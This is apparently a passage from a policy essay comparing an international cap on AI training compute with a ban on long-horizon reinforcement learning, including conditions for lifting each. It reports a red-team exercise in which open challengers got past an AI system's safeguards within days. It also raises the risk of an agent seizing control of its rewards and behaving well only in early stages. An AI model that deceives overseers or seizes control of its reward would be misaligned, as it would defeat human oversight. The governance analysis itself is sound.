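|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
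| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

The most accurate condition for raising the cap is also the hardest to write. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised its cap too early. A rule based on incidents has a different weakness, because someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

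Finke therefore proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write the conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the countries couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw after an extraordinary event by giving four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

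A government that wants the cap to end therefore has a reason to reject every proposed condition and wait. Five years is also long enough for a fixed cap to lose most of its effect. If training methods became six times as efficient each year, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could by then train a model that would take 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP today, more than fifteen times the compute used to train Grok 4.

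A compute cap is easier to relax gradually than a technique ban. Officials could raise it from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, let a few developers train at the new limit, test those models for a year and then decide whether to raise it further. They could lower the cap again if the tests went badly, though they couldn't recall any weights already published.

A ban on long-horizon RL has no obvious halfway point. If governments lifted it, developers could immediately apply the method to the largest models they had trained to imitate. Governments could instead lift it in stages, by allowing rewards for results an hour away, then a day, then a month, or by setting a small RL compute allowance and increasing it. The limits at each stage would be easier to evade than a limit on total compute, and Cohen would expect a capable agent to behave well in the early stages.

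But lifting a technique ban would require settling a narrower question than raising a compute cap. Researchers would have to show that they can train a capable agent on distant rewards without giving it a reason to seize control of those rewards. To raise a compute cap, the signatories would have to agree that larger models were safe enough in every way that worried them, including dangers unrelated to rewards.
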